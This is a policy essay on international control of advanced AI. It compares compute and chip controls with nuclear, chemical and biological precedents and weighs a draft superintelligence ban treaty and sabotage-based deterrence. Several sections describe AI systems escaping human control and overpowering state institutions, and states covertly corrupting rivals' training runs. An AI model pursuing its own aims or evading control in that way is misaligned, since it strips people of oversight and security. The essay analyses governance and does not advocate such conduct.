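Nuclear controls affect few people because a bomb needs a rare material that takes large and unusual plants to make. If a weapon's ingredients are common, officials have to watch many more people.

| Danger | What it takes | Whom the controls reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Nuclear firms and their suppliers |
| Chemical weapons for an army | Tonnes of industrial chemicals | Several thousand chemical plants |
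| Home-made bomb | Chemicals from a shop | Shops and their customers |
| Virus built from ordered DNA | DNA, a laboratory and skill | DNA firms and their customers |
| Virus that is already spreading | One infected person | Potentially everyone |

In the European Union, shops must report suspicious purchases of chemicals that can be used to make explosives, and members of the public cannot buy strong hydrogen peroxide without a licence. These restrictions are mild, but they affect ordinary shoppers, whereas controls on uranium do not.

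Common materials do not always lead to controls on everyone, because the controls needed also depend on how much material a catastrophe would take. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a few litres of home-made sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. An inspection system that looks for tonnes would miss such a group. Governments can tolerate this gap because killing millions of people with sarin would take far more of it, but they could not tolerate the same gap for a contagious virus, since a small amount could spread.

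A large weapons programme can also be hard to detect. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments did not understand how large it was until a scientist defected in 1989. Tanks for growing anthrax look much like tanks for making vaccines. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would expose business secrets without catching cheats. The Soviet case partly supports that argument, though regular visits might have made the programme harder to hide.

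Even uranium becomes hard to track once it has been enriched. Iran's missing stock of enriched uranium would fill about 23 litres as metal, or roughly two buckets. Iran stores it as a bulkier compound, but a few trucks could still move it. Inspectors therefore have to catch a country while it is running the enrichment plant, because the product is very hard to find again once they lose track of it.

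Controls on knowledge threaten freedom of speech. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information. The failure did little harm because readers could not build a bomb without plutonium, and the scarcity of that material made it safer to leave speech free.

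Biology offers less of this protection. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) warns that researchers have already altered pathogens in ways that could kill millions or even billions of people. For example, two teams altered a bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2011 a US advisory board asked scientific journals to leave out the details, but it reversed its position the next year, and the journals published both papers. Repeating the work would have required the right training, but no material as scarce as plutonium.

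Smallpox shows how a danger can move from one row of the table to another. WHO teams inspect the two official stores of the virus, in Russia and the United States, which is as narrow as any nuclear control. But in 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using DNA they had ordered by post. Governments now have to think about every company that sells DNA and every customer who buys it, as well as the two stores. If machines that make long stretches of DNA become cheap enough for people to keep at home, even screening the companies will not be enough.

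Controls can therefore stay narrow only while some necessary step requires something rare and hard to disguise. This is why many proposals to limit advanced AI start with the specialised chips it uses.

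## What proposals to limit advanced AI would require

Leading AI companies train their models on thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025. Only a few firms can make the best chips, so governments might be able to limit advanced AI by watching chip factories and data centres instead of the whole population. Proposals range from a club that compares national laws to a treaty that would let its members bomb a data centre.

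### Standards without inspectors

Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, makes one of the least demanding proposals, a standards body that governments could set up within months. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, he sees little hope that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI. Members of the standards body might agree, for example, that companies must let outsiders test their models, and that AI may develop its own successors only under strict supervision. Each member would then write these rules into its own law.

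The body would read each country's laws, collect data from firms that rent out computing power, and publish which countries met the standards. It would not send inspectors into companies. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The Netherlands, for instance, could refuse to sell its machines for making advanced chips to countries that did not.

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 governments created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has only 40 members, but about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards because banks avoid countries on its blacklist. A voluntary standard can put heavy pressure on outsiders. A poor country that would lose its supply of chips by refusing the AI rules could reasonably ask for a vote on them.

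Reading a country's laws also reveals little about whether anyone obeys them. Data from computing firms would help, but a government could still hide its own military project.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also called for a standards body, but one led by the United States, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. Washington might find this easier to accept, but China would presumably stay out.

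### The September 2026 statement

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister had organised. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and tell one another about serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

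Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A true equivalent of that agency would require much more of states than Trager's body, because it would send inspectors. But the leaders agreed only to explore the idea. Their statement is not binding and does not specify which capabilities would matter, so they gave up no sovereignty by signing it. Pope Leo XIV's request for a shared framework is about as modest.

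More than 30 leaders had endorsed the statement by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and some of the biggest AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks a global agreement would take years, during which companies would carry on as before. Its director says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. This would need no new international authority, but it would do little about a company that doesn't operate or sell anything there.

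### A treaty to ban superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI makes a similar demand in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, because he thinks nobody knows how to control such a system.

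The letter does not explain how a ban would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does so in a draft treaty of 15 articles. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

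The draft limits how much arithmetic a computer may do while training a model, since more computing generally produces more capable AI.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, after the treaty's officials have had access to the code and data |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, unless officials grant an exception, for example for medical AI |
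| More than 10²³, to improve a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, released in January 2025. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would let people keep using these models but stop companies from building better chatbots.

The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. This number of chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger set. Private owners could keep ownership of their chips, but might have to move them into a monitored data centre and use them remotely.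 Inspectors, cameras and power meters would then check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

#### Who would be watched

Better methods can improve AI without extra computing power. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Countries would have to prohibit funding, publishing or teaching the banned research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

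| Group | Rough number | What they could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | American and Chinese officials may interview them, check where they work and put auditors in their offices |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 | A national agency keeps in touch with those whose work is close to restricted research |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | Officials mostly check the companies |
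| People who only use existing AI | Most of the public | No monitoring |

The 5,000 people in the first row are fewer than one in a million of the world's population, so the draft would cover far fewer people than Bostrom's neck cameras. But the controls on them would be more personal than most nuclear inspections, and officials could keep checking on them after they left the field.

These researchers would also have little protection against the officials. A technical body would decide what counts as restricted research, and in urgent cases its director could change the definition for 30 days without anyone's approval. Researchers could ask for changes, but the draft provides no court to hear their appeals.

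*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes a related plan that would slow AI down without banning superintelligence outright. Inspectors would work inside laboratories and data centres and could question employees about their work. This would be just as intrusive for them, even though their companies could go on improving AI.

#### A treaty run by two governments

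An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it, each with a veto over any decision. Amendments they agreed on would bind all the other members, so the council would have supranational authority over every member except those two. Brazil, for example, would have to accept future rules that it had no vote on.

The same veto would let the United States and China block surprise inspections, because the whole council must approve each one. The Chemical Weapons Convention is formally stricter, since no single country can block an inspection under it. Still, the two powers would have inspectors at each other's declared data centres, and each would promise not to obstruct the other's spy satellites and similar monitoring methods. The veto would matter most if either country had a secret site. Military data centres could also get lighter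 physical inspections.

Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable their larger sets of chips. A country outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from members and might face sanctions. If there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy them by force. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly, could not seize territory or change the government, and would have to stop once the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

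A state could therefore be bound without its consent. Kant's argument might allow an attack on the computers in self-defence, but only if the danger was real. The draft assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a government could be attacked for training an ordinary chatbot, even though force would have to be necessary and proportionate.

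### What Washington and Beijing object to

The US government has rejected international control of AI at the United Nations two years in a row. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier President Trump had offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, so his government was open to some international verification.

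In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle AI, and compared people who worry about it to those who warn about climate change. The Indian Express's *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* notes that the United States, China and India had not signed the leaders' statement the day before. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" to explain why he would not slow down.

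The sovereignty objection is reasonable in principle, because American voters can dismiss a president who regulates AI badly but not an international official. However, the leaders' statement creates no official who could overrule Washington, and the draft treaty gives the United States a veto. If sovereignty were the only concern, Brazil would have more reason to reject the draft than the United States. The US government also imposes its own controls on AI when it wants to. In 2026 it used export rules to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which, as Persuasion recounts, forced the company to switch them off for everyone. The government's main reason for refusing a ban is probably the race with China.

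China has also rejected calls to slow AI down, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, but it is keener on international institutions. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Völkerrechtsblog describes as a treaty-based body that would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share technology. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a mainly Chinese group of experts, would put the United Nations at the centre and criticises export controls on technology. China has an obvious interest in such a body because it cannot freely buy the best American chips, but that interest does not show that it would let foreigners count its own chips.

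WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports exploring a new institution. However, he cannot create one without the UN's member states. At a 2026 UN meeting on AI in Geneva, one speaker called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible", according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* (2026).

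### A rival that cheats

Even a government that wanted a ban might fear that its rival would cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about one with the power of 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

A hidden set of 1,000 chips would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, in about four months. Someone could therefore break the rule before anyone noticed. It is much less clear that this would be enough to build superintelligence, since nobody knows how much computing that takes.

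The temptation to cheat also depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. If both thought it would kill everyone, including its builders, neither would see a reason to build it secretly. They would be in a weakest-link game, and inspections might be enough. But a government that expects to control superintelligence has a reason to cheat even if everyone else obeys. The draft's commentary calls this incentive illusory, and Trump's remark suggests he would disagree. Better inspections cannot settle that disagreement, so supporters of a treaty first have to convince leaders that the danger is real.

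### Can officials know enough to plan a technology?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner could collect it. Economists who follow him argue similarly that nobody can know in advance which new technologies will be useful, so people have to find out by trying them.

The draft treaty goes well beyond a ban. Its officials would keep a list of permitted training methods, decide which projects deserved exceptions and perhaps limit how many AI chips the world made each year. Hayek's followers would have good reason to expect mistakes, because these decisions require more knowledge than a ban does. A government can ban nerve gas, for example, without knowing which chemicals industry will need in 20 years.

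Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, gives an example of the benefits such mistakes could prevent. AI that can design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against every such virus. Officials could permit specialised AI for vaccine research, but they would never learn what a more general system might have discovered.

Companies do not have this knowledge either. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so their draft limits computing instead of capabilities. Hayek's argument works best when people can survive their mistakes and learn from them. It is a strong argument against having officials choose which kinds of medical AI to allow, but a much weaker one for letting companies find out by experiment whether they can control superintelligence.

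### Free inquiry

The research rules would restrict what people may publish and teach. The draft cites American nuclear law as a precedent, since it makes certain information secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. The draft describes restricting research as normally a bad idea but unavoidable here. It also suggests that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

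Severe penalties would be especially worrying because the line between legal and illegal research is vague. Suppose a student finds a cheaper way to train a translation program. The method might also make general AI cheaper to train, so she might have to ask an official whether she could tell anyone about it. Many researchers would probably choose a safer subject, and the public would lose some harmless discoveries as well as dangerous ones.

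The rules could also prolong the ban by restricting research needed to lift it. One suggested condition for lifting the ban is that researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI do what people intend. Some of that work requires studying how capable models learn. Researchers could use older models and apply for exceptions, but they might miss problems that appear only in more advanced models.

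People already accept limits on publishing recipes for biological weapons, so the principle of free inquiry does not by itself rule out limits on AI research. But a rule against publishing one recipe restricts much less than a rule against improving a whole technology.

### Would a ban protect sovereignty?

Miotti argues that superintelligent AI could overpower a country's security institutions and pursue aims of its own. If so, no state would remain sovereign. A state that accepted limits on its chips would be giving up a small part of its sovereignty to keep the rest. By this reasoning, someone who values national independence above everything else should support a ban on superintelligence, even though loss of sovereignty is the usual objection to one.

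The argument is good if its factual premise is true. Persuasion's reply denies this, saying that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the fear that AI will take over. But the argument does not depend entirely on AI escaping control. If one country built superintelligence and kept control of it, the others might still lose their independence. That gives Norway or Kenya a strong reason to want limits, but a country that expects to win the race has less reason to want them. This difference may help explain why so many middle-sized countries signed the September statement while the United States and China did not.

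Scher and colleagues reason similarly about whether their treaty could lead to tyranny. They accept that governments could abuse central data centres and lists of researchers. But they think that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, which one to ten people might then control. They consider that a greater danger than the treaty.

Even if they are right, the argument supports only some kind of ban. It does not justify letting two governments rewrite the rules for everyone else, or denying researchers an appeal to a court. Thiel's warning about what frightened people will accept applies more to those powers than to a limit on chips.

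### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how rival states might restrain one another without a treaty or a world body. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that if a country tried to build superintelligence first, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it. If the country succeeded, it might be able to dominate them, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone might suffer.

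States that feared a rival's bid for dominance in AI could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on power stations and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To make it more stable, they want states to agree on how such a conflict would escalate and to build large data centres away from cities. They also want governments to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

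This approach requires no international authority and almost no monitoring of the public, but it would still affect sovereignty. The great powers would live with the threat of attacks on their territory, and a country with no means of sabotage would depend on their judgement. On the non-domination view, weaker countries might be worse off than under a treaty, which could at least give them rules to appeal to.

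The plan's main difficulty is knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is obvious, but AI improves gradually, and a data centre that serves ordinary customers may look from outside like one that is training something dangerous. If each of two rivals had a 2 per cent chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over 20 years would be

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55 per cent.

Sabotage also works only before training is complete. After that, someone can copy the model onto other computers before the missiles arrive.

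Deterrence works better with some treaty measures, such as inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. The draft treaty also relies on the threat of sabotage, though it adds agreed limits and requires sanctions first except in emergencies. Governments that wanted a treaty would therefore still need a believable threat of force.

### If dangerous AI needs fewer chips

These controls would have to widen if dangerous AI needed fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching DeepSeek's R1 would take about 5 × 10²³ operations by December 2026, half the treaty's upper limit.

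The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow the fall in the number of operations needed to do the same work. The table shows how long it would take before work that now needs 10²⁴ operations, an amount the treaty bans, could be done with 10²², an amount anyone may use without approval.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until the work needs no approval |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 |
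| 2 times | 7 |
| 1.5 times | 11 |
| 1.1 times | 48 |

Improvement may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

Officials could lower the limits as methods improved, but the limits would then cover smaller computers. A home computer with a tenth of the power of one H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after six years the same computer could do equivalent work in about five months, provided it had enough memory. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

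A ban on advanced AI would put researchers' freedom in conflict with everyone else's privacy. If governments leave research free, they may eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers or give up the ban. Restricting research would remove the reason to search millions of homes, but a few thousand people would lose much of their freedom to work and publish. Even then, the restrictions might only delay the problem, because a few people with ordinary computers could make the decisive discovery in secret.

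Controls might also have to cover how people use existing models. The draft lets people run these models because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to do much of the work of building superintelligence. The Indian Express reports that models now help to design their successors. If people can use existing models to do the banned research, inspectors would have to check what those models are being used for, as well as checking that nobody trains a new one.
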